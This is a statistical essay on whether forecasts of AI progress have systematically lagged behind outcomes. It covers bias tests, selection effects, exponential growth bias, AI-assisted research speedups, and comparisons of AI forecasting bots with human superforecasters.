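Since 2021, forecasts of AI test scores have been too low more often than too high. Forecasters may have a lasting bias, they may have been unlucky a few times, or people may mostly check the forecasts that were likely to look too low. Statistical tests can help distinguish these explanations, but they need many independent results, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

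### Average errors and percentiles

The simplest test is to average the signed errors (outcome minus forecast) and check whether chance alone could explain the result. The AI Digest survey's average error of +6.5 points comes from only four benchmarks, with errors ranging from −7 to +20, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −13 to +26. The survey is therefore compatible with no bias or with a large bias in either direction.

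One big miss can also dominate an average. The Hypermind forecasts for June 2022 were too low by 11.6 points on average, but leaving out the MATH benchmark cuts this to 3 points. Counting how many forecasts were too low avoids this problem but ignores the size of the misses. Three of the four forecasts were too low, and a fair coin gives at least three heads in four tosses 31 percent of the time.

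When forecasts come with a full probability distribution, a better test is to check whether outcomes are spread evenly across the forecasts' percentiles, as Prieto did for the Metaculus tournament. This test can also reveal ranges that were too narrow, because outcomes then cluster in the lowest and highest percentiles.

According to Open Philanthropy's version of his analysis, the finding of no overall bias came from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual and expected share of outcomes below any percentile. With 69 questions, that gap has to exceed about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If 65 percent of outcomes had landed above the median, the gap at the median would have been only 15 points, so the test could easily have missed a substantial bias.

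The biases Prieto found within single types of question may not be permanent. He traced the biggest misses on computing power to a spike in the price of graphics processors, probably caused by pandemic supply problems and cryptocurrency mining. The spike was temporary, but it made several forecasts wrong at once. He told a Metaculus employee that he was about 80 percent confident that forecasters had underestimated benchmarks so far, but that he expected they had already begun to correct for this. Metaculus then opened a question on how far its forecasters would keep underestimating benchmarks. Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak evidence of the opposite bias.

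Both tests need forecasts made a fixed time before the outcome, unlike the nearly perfect last-day forecast on Barnett's MATH question. Metaculus lists that question's "spot scoring time" as 15 December 2021, two days after it opened. The forecast as of that date would be a much better test of foresight.

### Four surprises, or one?

Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave four AI results chances of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent, and all four happened. If the results were independent, the forecast chance of all four happening would be the product of these, or about 3 in 100,000. That would be overwhelming evidence that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

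The results were not independent, though, because a general improvement in language models raises scores on all four tests. Epoch AI found that the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were closely correlated and suggested that they measure a shared underlying capability. In the extreme case, any AI good enough for gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, the least likely result, also reaches the other three scores. The chance of all four is then 2.3 percent, the highest possible, because it can't exceed the chance of gold alone.

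| Chance of all the results | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All four, if independent | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| All four, if one cause drove them | Up to 2.3% | Up to 8.6% |
| Three benchmarks only, if independent | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Three benchmarks only, if one cause drove them | Up to 7.2% | Up to 21.4% |

Even moderate dependence among the four results makes it much more likely that all of them happen. Suppose the superforecasters saw a 10 percent chance of a "fast" world in which the results had chances of 70, 60, 80 and 20 percent, and much smaller chances otherwise. This is consistent with the probabilities they gave, yet all four results would happen about 0.7 percent of the time, more than 200 times as often as if they were independent.

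*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit correlated questions. If many questions depend on who wins an election, he can assume one winner and answer them all accordingly. He then has an even chance of beating every calibrated rival, but fails completely if he assumed the wrong winner. Similarly, a group that makes an honest mistake about one underlying trend will look biased on dozens of questions that depend on it.

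The last two rows of the table leave out the Olympiad because that question asked when AI would win gold. If AI had not won by 2025, the question would still be open and unscored, so it is in the record only because AI won early.

The meaning of the three benchmark probabilities is also somewhat uncertain, because the Forecasting Research Institute calls them the chances of the "achieved outcomes" in its summary without defining the range of scores each one covers. If each covers a narrow band around the actual score, small probabilities are normal. A forecaster who divides probability equally among ten bands gives 10 percent to whichever one occurs. The institute also reports that the scores were significantly higher than expected, so the forecasts were clearly too low, but the products above may exaggerate the error.

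If the probabilities instead cover every score at least as high as the actual one, the products are still misleading, because the outcome itself sets the threshold. An unbiased forecaster would give such thresholds a 50 percent chance on average, and four 50 percent chances multiply to only 6 percent. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining test results, corrects for this. Under this method, an unbiased forecaster with independent errors would have a 0.8 percent chance of getting a product as small as the superforecasters' and a 13 percent chance of getting one as small as the experts'. The superforecasters' record still looks bad, but the experts' could plausibly be bad luck, even before allowing for dependence between errors.

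### Baselines and backtests

A naive baseline, such as an extension of the existing trend, helps show whether anyone could have done better at the time. Comparing forecasts with outcomes alone doesn't show this. Suppose the trend on a benchmark pointed to 60 percent, forecasters predicted 50, and the result was 70. Extending the trend would have halved their 20-point miss. The other half came from an acceleration that was not yet in the data.

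"No change" is a poor baseline for record scores because a record can't fall, so this forecast is always either right or too low. A uniform distribution can also be a misleading baseline. About 30 percent of the Metaculus tournament forecasts did worse than one, but a Metaculus employee pointed out that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice does worse than a uniform distribution a third of the time. Metaculus analyzed all its own AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines. It argued that claims of near-chance performance relied on a small subset of questions, or on treating a Brier score of 0.207 as no better than a coin flip's 0.25. Forecasts can beat a baseline and still all be too low, so beating one doesn't rule out a lag.

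A backtest runs a forecasting method on past data. It can produce many forecasts without years of waiting, but each forecast must use only the data available on its date, including figures that later turned out to be wrong. The AI Digest respondents worked from an outdated revenue figure for OpenAI, so a backtest that used the corrected figure would give the method an advantage the respondents didn't have.

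The analyst's own knowledge is harder to freeze. Someone who designs a method in 2026 knows that progress sped up after 2024 and will be tempted to choose a curve that bends upwards. Language models used as forecasters have a similar problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model which seems to match human forecasters may be copying their published forecasts.

Backtests also tend to provide less evidence than their number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts cover overlapping periods. A method that makes a one-year forecast every month for two years produces 24 forecasts, but together they cover only 35 months. One acceleration in that period would affect most of them.

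### Predictable changes of mind

Researchers can also test forecasts before the outcome is known, by looking at how they change. If a forecaster expects that next month he will, on average, say 40 percent, he has no reason to say 30 percent today. In symbols, with π for the stated probability, a rational forecaster satisfies

E[π(next) | all earlier forecasts] = π(now)

Forecasters who lag break this rule. On average, their revisions move towards faster progress, so an outsider who noticed the pattern could predict the next one.

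Forecasts can follow the rule and still fall more often than they rise. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance each month of reaching a milestone, and a question asks whether it will do so within a year. The right forecast starts at 46 percent and drops to 43 after a month without success. It will probably keep falling every month. But the 95 percent chance of a drop of just under 3 points balances the 5 percent chance of a 54-point jump to certainty, so the average revision is zero. A researcher who looked only at questions that were still open would see steadily falling forecasts and wrongly conclude that the forecasters had been too optimistic.

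Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in his uncertainty. The proof is short. For one revision from π to π′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

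(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

and the right-hand side averages zero because the average of π′ is π.

For a question that eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so total movement should average π(1 − π), where π is the first forecast. For example, the chance of two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25 percent. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

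In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made of nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved 20 percent more than they should have. Those forecasters changed their minds too much, which is a different fault from being slow.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting a lag. A forecaster who goes from 10 to 90 percent in 80 steps of one point has a total movement of only 0.008, and his uncertainty is the same at the end as at the start, so he passes almost perfectly. Yet if a panel did this on question after question, always towards faster progress, it would be very strong evidence of a lag. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at finding drift towards one outcome. The obvious one averages the revisions themselves, counting those towards faster progress as positive.

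*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* suggests checking whether a rise in the forecast on one day makes a rise on the next more likely, which would mean that forecasters absorb news slowly. Its author admits that he is slow to update on questions he rarely follows, and that he updates when a question reaches the front page, usually toward the crowd's forecast.

Forecast dates are harder to test than probabilities. A probability has to stay between 0 and 100%, but nothing limits how far an expected date can reasonably move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without some information about the forecaster's uncertainty, any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster, however erratic the sequence is. The 13-year shift in the surveys of AI researchers between 2022 and 2023 therefore does not prove irrationality. A series of probabilities that AI will reach the milestone before a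 fixed year, such as 2040, would be easier to judge.

The series should also follow the same people over time, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* does. A lag would produce repeated revisions in one direction, whereas the *AI 2027* team moved their forecasts later and then earlier. Lifland and colleagues intend to update their forecasts regularly, which makes such records more useful, because forecasters who publish only after a big change of mind leave out the months when their views stayed the same.

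### Which forecasts get counted

Even a correct test gives the wrong answer if the outcomes influence which forecasts are in the sample. For AI, the most serious problem is that early arrivals resolve first. Suppose 100 milestones are equally likely to arrive at any time over the next ten years, and forecasters correctly give each a median of five years. A researcher who checks only the milestones that have arrived gets these results:

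| Years since the forecast | Milestones reached | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3.5 years early |
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 years early |
| 8 | 80 | 1 year early |
| 10 | 100 | On time |

Even perfect forecasts can seem to lag badly until the last milestones arrive. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) shows how lopsided the rules of a real question can be. It asked about a set of visual puzzles, and four forecasters gave a median forecast of July 2026. The question resolved in December 2024, about 18 months before that median. If AI had kept failing, the question could have stayed open until the end of 2199. One remedy is to count overdue milestones as late, as Asterisk did with the 2016 survey. A better one is to ask for the probability of success by a fixed date, because every question then resolves by that date.

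Benchmark designers prefer tests that are hard but not hopeless, which also exaggerates the lag at first. The choice of forecasting questions may exaggerate it further, because few people write questions about tests on which they expect no progress, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. The bias can reverse later as benchmarks saturate, which leading ones often do within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. If the forecast score is 90 percent, the actual score can be at most 10 points higher but could be far more than 10 points lower, so the average error can hide a lag.

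People also retell the surprising misses. Suppose an unbiased forecaster answers 20 independent questions and a critic reports only the three with the most unexpectedly high outcomes. On average, those land at about the 95th, 90th and 86th percentiles. Multiplying the chances of results at least that high, as in the tournament example, gives about 1 in 1,500, even though the forecaster is unbiased. A critic who thinks forecasters are too cautious exaggerates the lag by selecting misses this way, while a list of failed promises by company leaders understates it.

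Long-range forecasts are missing from the record for now, and it is unclear whether this makes the lag look larger or smaller. If AGI arrives by 2030, superforecasters in the tournament will look far too cautious, because they gave only a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by then. AI experts gave 9 percent, though *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that only five of them answered. Leaving such forecasts out may therefore hide a lag. But promises too vague to resolve are also missing, and many of those were probably too optimistic, so leaving them out makes forecasters as a whole seem to lag more than they did.

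### A study that could settle the question

A good study would choose its benchmarks at random from all those released in a given year, including obscure ones on which models might make no progress. It would treat revenue, adoption and other economic measures as separate categories. The same panel would forecast every question on the same day, after reading a current description of the best models and the settings used to test them. Each panelist would give a full probability distribution for the best score after 6, 12 and 24 months, and would revise it every quarter, whether or not anything had changed.

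At the start, the organisers would publish a trend forecast for each question and the exact test they planned to run. They would later report every result. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and that evaluators keep some test problems under strict access controls so that developers can't train on them.

The difficult part is getting enough independent results. If forecasters are biased such that 75 percent of outcomes land above their medians, a study needs about 29 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the 5 percent level. If the true share is 65 percent, it needs about 85. Questions about AI overlap, however. When any two of *n* questions have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

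*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty benchmarks a year with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.9, so detecting the larger bias would take about 15 years and the smaller one about 45. With a correlation of 0.2, it would take about 7 and 20 years. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand of them are worth no more than two.

Comparing the panel with the trend forecasts partly avoids this problem. An unexpected acceleration makes both the panel's forecasts and the trend line too low, so subtracting one error from the other removes much of the error that the questions share. A few years of data might then be enough to show whether forecasters predict less progress than the trend they can already see. To tell whether the trend itself is consistently too slow, we would need to estimate how often AI progress speeds up, and there have been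 too few accelerations to do that.

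## Why do forecasts run behind, and what corrects them?

AI forecasts run behind partly because forecasters start from outdated information and extend a trend that has since sped up. There is direct evidence for both causes. A third, underestimating how much AI helps with AI research, became visible in 2026 but is hard to measure. People also blame poor intuition for exponential growth, attachment to the status quo and fear of sounding extreme, but for AI forecasters these explanations are still mostly conjecture.

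### Outdated information

If a capability doubles every *T* months, evidence that is *d* months old understates its current level by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*). At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, six-month-old evidence understates the level by a factor of about 3.2. At the earlier pace of about seven months per doubling, the same six-month lag gave a factor of only 1.8.

The AI Digest survey's FrontierMath forecasts jumped after OpenAI announced o3, which shows how much one new result can matter. The survey's SWE-bench Verified forecasts show the limits of this explanation. Epoch AI found that some respondents reasoned from a best score of 55 percent when o3 had already reached about 72, because the organisers updated the survey's reference figures several weeks late. The old figure probably lowered their forecasts, yet the overall median was still seven points too high.

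Forecasters can correct for old data by dating every starting figure and adjusting for the growth since then. This works for short delays but becomes unreliable for long ones. Evidence that is 16 months old, about as old as the evidence in a typical academic paper at publication, must be multiplied by 22 at the current pace of growth but only by 5 at the old pace. In that case, looking for a newer test is better than trusting either number.

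### When the trend changes

A forecaster who expects a doubling every *F* months, when the real time is *T*, will be too low after *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T* − *t*/*F*)

If a forecaster assumes that AI time horizons double every 7 months when they actually double every 3.6, his forecast for a year ahead will be about 3.1 times too low. If he also starts from six-month-old evidence, the two errors multiply and the forecast will be nearly ten times too low. LEAP's experts seem to have underestimated the growth rate in spring 2026, when their median forecast for the 80 percent time horizon matched the 2019–2025 pace.

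Switching to the newest pace immediately would have been risky too, as estimates for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that spring show. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 87 hours from the model's jump on a capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated about 40 hours, and about six hours at an 80 percent success rate. METR then measured an 80 percent horizon about half as long as Todd had estimated, and even in November the best public models had a 50 percent horizon of only 27 hours.

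Todd himself argued that one model should barely change the estimated trend. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount that it couldn't repeat.

Averaging the old and new trends is a reasonable response to this kind of uncertainty. If *g* is the number of doublings per year, the standard formula is

*g* = *w* × *g*(new) + (1 − *w*) × *g*(old), with *w* = *v*/(*v* + *e*)

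Here *v* is the variance in the true pace from one period to the next, and *e* is the variance of the error in measuring the new pace. When they are equal, each trend gets half the weight. The old pace is 1.7 doublings a year and the new one 3.3, so the forecaster expects 2.5, or one every 4.8 months. After a year, his forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.75 if the new pace holds, and too high by the same factor if the old one returns. If he had picked one pace and been wrong, his forecast would have been off by a factor of 3.1.

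The weight on the new trend should rise as more models come out and *e* shrinks. Todd blames some of his own misses on forecasting a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Doing this becomes a bias only if the forecaster continues after the evidence has accumulated.

Forecasters can also have good reasons to expect a slowdown that doesn't come. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

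A change of trend may also be limited to certain skills. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The acceleration is therefore weak evidence of equally fast progress in household robotics or legal advice.

### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a rapidly rising series of numbers, and 90 percent gave less than half the correct value. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, their answers fit a factor of αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly above and β is typically below 0.2. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 who sees a quantity double five times expects it to double only once over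 the next period of the same length.

More data can make people underestimate exponential growth even further. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers asked 128 psychology students to extrapolate the same curves. Some saw three numbers, such as 3, 20 and 148, while others saw seven covering the same range. The students who saw seven gave answers about a third as large. They were less willing to write down a large number, though no less sensitive to growth. AI companies now release models so often that each looks like a small step, which could have a similar effect on forecasters, though this is a guess.

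The bias also affects estimates of the recent past. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high at first and too low at the end, and understated the growth by 45.7 percent.

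Knowing about the bias doesn't correct it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections and asked how many it would have in 30 days. Half the students read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and the others read that cases doubled every three days. Both describe the same growth rate, so the correct answer for both groups was about a million.

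| How the question described growth | Median answer | Doublings this implies (correct: 10) | Expected others to answer too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 percent a day | 15,000 | 3.9 | 83% |
| Doubling every three days | 256,000 | 8.0 | 91% |

Most students knew that people underestimate exponential growth, yet most still underestimated it. Expressing growth as doubling times removed much of the error. Logarithmic charts can help too. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested 122 volunteers in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* and found that estimates from such charts were near the correct value when cases grew by an average of 31 percent a day, though the advantage was less consistent at higher growth rates.

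All these participants answered by intuition, and Wagenaar and Timmers allowed only 20 seconds per problem. AI forecasters can use a calculator, and METR already publishes doubling times and logarithmic charts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* blames "exponential blindness" for repeated underestimates of AI, but doesn't test this against other causes. LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026 looks like exponential growth at an outdated rate, which is a different error. Growth bias fits the panel's longer forecast better, since the median expert expected the next 1.2 doublings to take until 2030. But some panelists may have expected a real slowdown. Showing a doubling time to a randomly chosen half of the panel would help separate the two explanations.

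### Caution and the status quo

Forecasters learn to favour the status quo because most questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. Metaculus builds this habit into the standard prompt for its own forecasting bots, with the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for predicting whether a government will fall by June, but bad advice for predicting a record score that has been rising for years, because the status quo there is continued growth.

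Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* similarly argues that forecasters who extrapolate from what AI does now will tend to overlook tasks it can't yet do at all, where most of its future economic value probably lies. This is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure the effect. The best evidence from AI forecasters is their written reasoning. Many LEAP panelists, for example, based their low odds for the Millennium problems on how rarely mathematicians had solved one. Their explanations don't show how much higher their forecasts would have been without that reasoning.

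Fear of looking foolish could lower public forecasts even when a forecaster's private beliefs are accurate. Suppose his reputation suffers *a* units of damage for each point he overestimates and *b* units for each point he underestimates. He minimizes the expected damage by stating the value that he thinks has a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*) of being too high. If overestimating does three times as much damage as underestimating, he will state his 25th percentile instead of his median, and three-quarters of outcomes will be above it. A company leader who is raising money may have the opposite incentive.

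Little evidence supports this explanation, and it can't account for the worst misses. The Hypermind contestants earned money for accuracy and still badly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark. Comparing signed and anonymous forecasts by the same people would test the explanation directly.

### Leaving out AI's help

If AI speeds up AI research by a factor of *u*, and capability would otherwise double every *T* months, a forecast that ignores the speedup will be too low by a factor of 2^((*u* − 1)*t*/*T*) after *t* months. If *u* is 1.7 and *T* is seven months, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.3 after a year.

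Many forecasters included this effect in 2026 but expected it to be small. In spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd doubted this, because METR had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Todd reckoned that this productivity gain would speed up progress only 1.2 times, because progress also depends on computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's November study implies a speed-up of about 1.7 at Anthropic.

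One warning had come from METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, which objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research. Another came in July from Thomas Kwa of METR, who started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed, and even if he was right, doubling each researcher's output doesn't double the pace of progress.

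METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. So the 2026 evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated AI's help, but doesn't show by how much.

Correcting for this can easily lead to double counting, because the 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever help AI was giving researchers when METR measured it. A forecaster who extends that trend should add only the *further* increase they expect in AI's help. The size of that increase depends on whether research runs into a bottleneck, and Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during its study.

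### Starting from the trend and updating

The simplest general remedy is to start with a dated trend line and require a reason for departing from it. The written reasons from AI Digest respondents offer some support for this. On RE-Bench, a machine-learning test where the outcome was 1.13, people who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave little explanation, such as calling their answer a naive guess. Those who forecast more than 1.2 tended to argue that companies would optimise heavily for such tasks. Those between 0.9 and 1.2, the range that contained the outcome, relied more on past rates of improvement. The support is limited because only some respondents explained their forecasts, and different ways of extending the trend gave different answers.

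Frequent updates correct a wrong trend before the error grows large. If a forecaster assumes a seven-month doubling time when the real one is 3.6 months, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.3 after three months and 3.1 after a year. But forecasters who update often can overreact to news. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes how, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets shifted towards predicting no further rise in American interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has chosen a flattering example, but avoiding overreaction matters for AI too, as the 87-hour estimate for Mythos shows.

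Giving more weight to forecasters with good records doesn't work well yet in AI because their records are too short. Suppose half a panel always predicts fast progress and the other half always predicts slow progress. After one fast year, the top forecasters all come from the first half, although none of them has shown that they can tell when the pace will change. A useful record would have to include both an acceleration and a slowdown. The AI Digest survey showed that long-range views don't identify the best forecasters either.

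More disclosure by AI companies would reduce the delay that outsiders can't correct on their own. If a company finishes a model four months before anyone outside learns its scores, public evidence understates AI capability by a factor of 2.2 at the current pace of progress. Disclosure wouldn't always lead forecasters to expect faster progress. METR's access to Anthropic's unreleased models had that effect on several of them, but OpenAI's data on its agents' daily work convinced Naam that the usual charts exaggerate what AI can do. He says he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

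### Can AI forecast its own progress?

AI forecasting systems could help keep forecasts and the information behind them up to date, because they can reread the news and revise hundreds of forecasts every day. They have also improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the commentator Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

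Cowen looks much closer to right. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

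Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts. Another problem is that the benchmark shows entrants the current price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The copier line* calculates that simply copying this price would have outscored 442 of the 527 entrants (84 percent), and that no entrant demonstrably beat it.

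Metaculus runs a fresher comparison, in which a team of bots competes with ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, on identical questions and can't see their answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores for each season, where zero means equal accuracy:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
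| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots nearly caught up with the Pros in spring 2026, although the trend from the first four seasons suggested they would fall further behind. The Pros still won 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won theirs by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. The questions opened between January and April, but Wilson did not publish the analysis until September, so the results were old by the time people read them.

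AI forecasters' skill on general questions may not carry over to forecasting AI progress. Typical questions in the Metaculus tournament were about how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing, which have little to do with what AI will be able to do. Matching superforecasters is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI, since superforecasters have badly underestimated its progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI released a solution in September. This is only one event, and events given a 5 percent chance should sometimes happen, but it gives no sign that AI forecasters avoid the human tendency to underestimate AI progress.

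The bots may even have learned it from people, through training data that describe older models and prompts that recommend the status quo. A simple test would be to run the same bots on questions about AI only, with and without the sentence recommending the status quo in the prompt.

### Why not move every date forward?

Even if forecasts have mostly been too late, making every one of them earlier by the average error may do little to improve their accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, raising the forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages by their average shortfall of 6.5 points would have removed the average error but reduced the typical miss only from 10.1 points to 9.8. The change would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified.

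Some respondents forecast SWE-bench Verified scores that were too high, for reasons that sound like good corrections to forecasting too low. They argued that companies were optimising for the test and that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right, and it can't fully explain why scores stopped at 81 percent.

A uniform shift can do more harm outside test scores. Respondents already expected three times as much public concern about AI as there turned out to be, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected laundry-folding robots too soon. Corrections can also add up unnoticed. If a forecaster moves a date six months earlier to allow for past underestimates, and an official who reads the forecast does the same, the final date is a year earlier than the evidence supports.

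Progress also changes how people behave. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes how its author overestimated the difference that Covid lockdowns would make because he hadn't expected people to stay at home voluntarily once hospitals filled up. A forecast that includes AI's help with research but leaves out how governments, companies and the public will respond could be wrong in the same way. Those responses might delay some capabilities and bring others forward.

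A forecaster who can't tell whether the current pace will last should therefore widen the range of dates instead of shifting the whole range. For a one-month time horizon, the range would run at least from September 2027 to May 2028. Someone preparing safeguards may need to have them ready by the earlier date because of the risk, even if they don't think that date is more likely.

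## Which technologies were misjudged, and in which direction?

Solar power has grown far faster than official projections, while nuclear power turned out much more expensive than its backers promised. Individual cases like these can't show whether forecasters generally expect too little or too much of new technology. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to check. He adds that most arguments he has seen about whether such forecasting works are purely anecdotal. A few systematic studies exist, and they are a better guide than famous mistakes.

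### Reviews of past forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as a success if the error in the date was at most 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by that rule, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. These figures understate the drop in accuracy because the rule allows larger errors at longer horizons. A five-year forecast can be off by 1.5 years in either direction and still succeed, while a 20-year forecast can be off by six.

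Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take to occur as to underestimate it, so technology forecasts in general don't seem to lag. An even split can still result from opposite biases, as it did in the Metaculus tournament.

Kott and Perconti's own study of 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 got a much better result. The forecasts came from five sources of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the average was 0.76. But a forecast counted as fully true if anyone in the world had demonstrated a working system by 2020, however early, so forecasters who expected every technology ten years later than it arrived could have earned a perfect score. The study also leaves out technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, which Kott and Perconti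 call a profound limitation.

Forecasts about information technology were the most accurate. In Kott and Perconti's study they scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for physical technologies such as weapons and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found more accurate forecasts for computers and robots, but couldn't explain the difference from their data. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications.

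Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. That fits the record on AI benchmarks, where forecasts improved once there was a visible trend to extend. However, a list of 100 likely inventions like Kahn and Wiener's is a poor test of whether forecasts lag behind technology, because it is marked down for inventions that never appear but not for ones it omits, such as the internet.

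### How far can a trend be trusted?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put Albright's idea on a mathematical footing. Their model describes the cost of one unit of a technology, such as a watt of solar panel. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + μ + *n*

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. The random shock *n* has a typical size of *K*. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so after a bad year costs continue from their new level instead of returning to the old trend. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change over the past *m* years.

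Such a forecast can fail because new shocks pile up, or because the drift was misjudged. Over a horizon of τ years, the shocks add τ*K*² to the expected squared error. An average taken over *m* years has an error variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that error in every year of the forecast, which adds τ²*K*²/*m*. The total is

expected squared error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

A longer record reduces only the second term. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record. At longer horizons, error in the estimated drift is the larger problem. The table applies the formula with *K* = 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's estimate for solar panels. An entry of 2 means the actual cost will typically be about twice or half the forecast.

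| Horizon | 5-year record | 16-year record | 33-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
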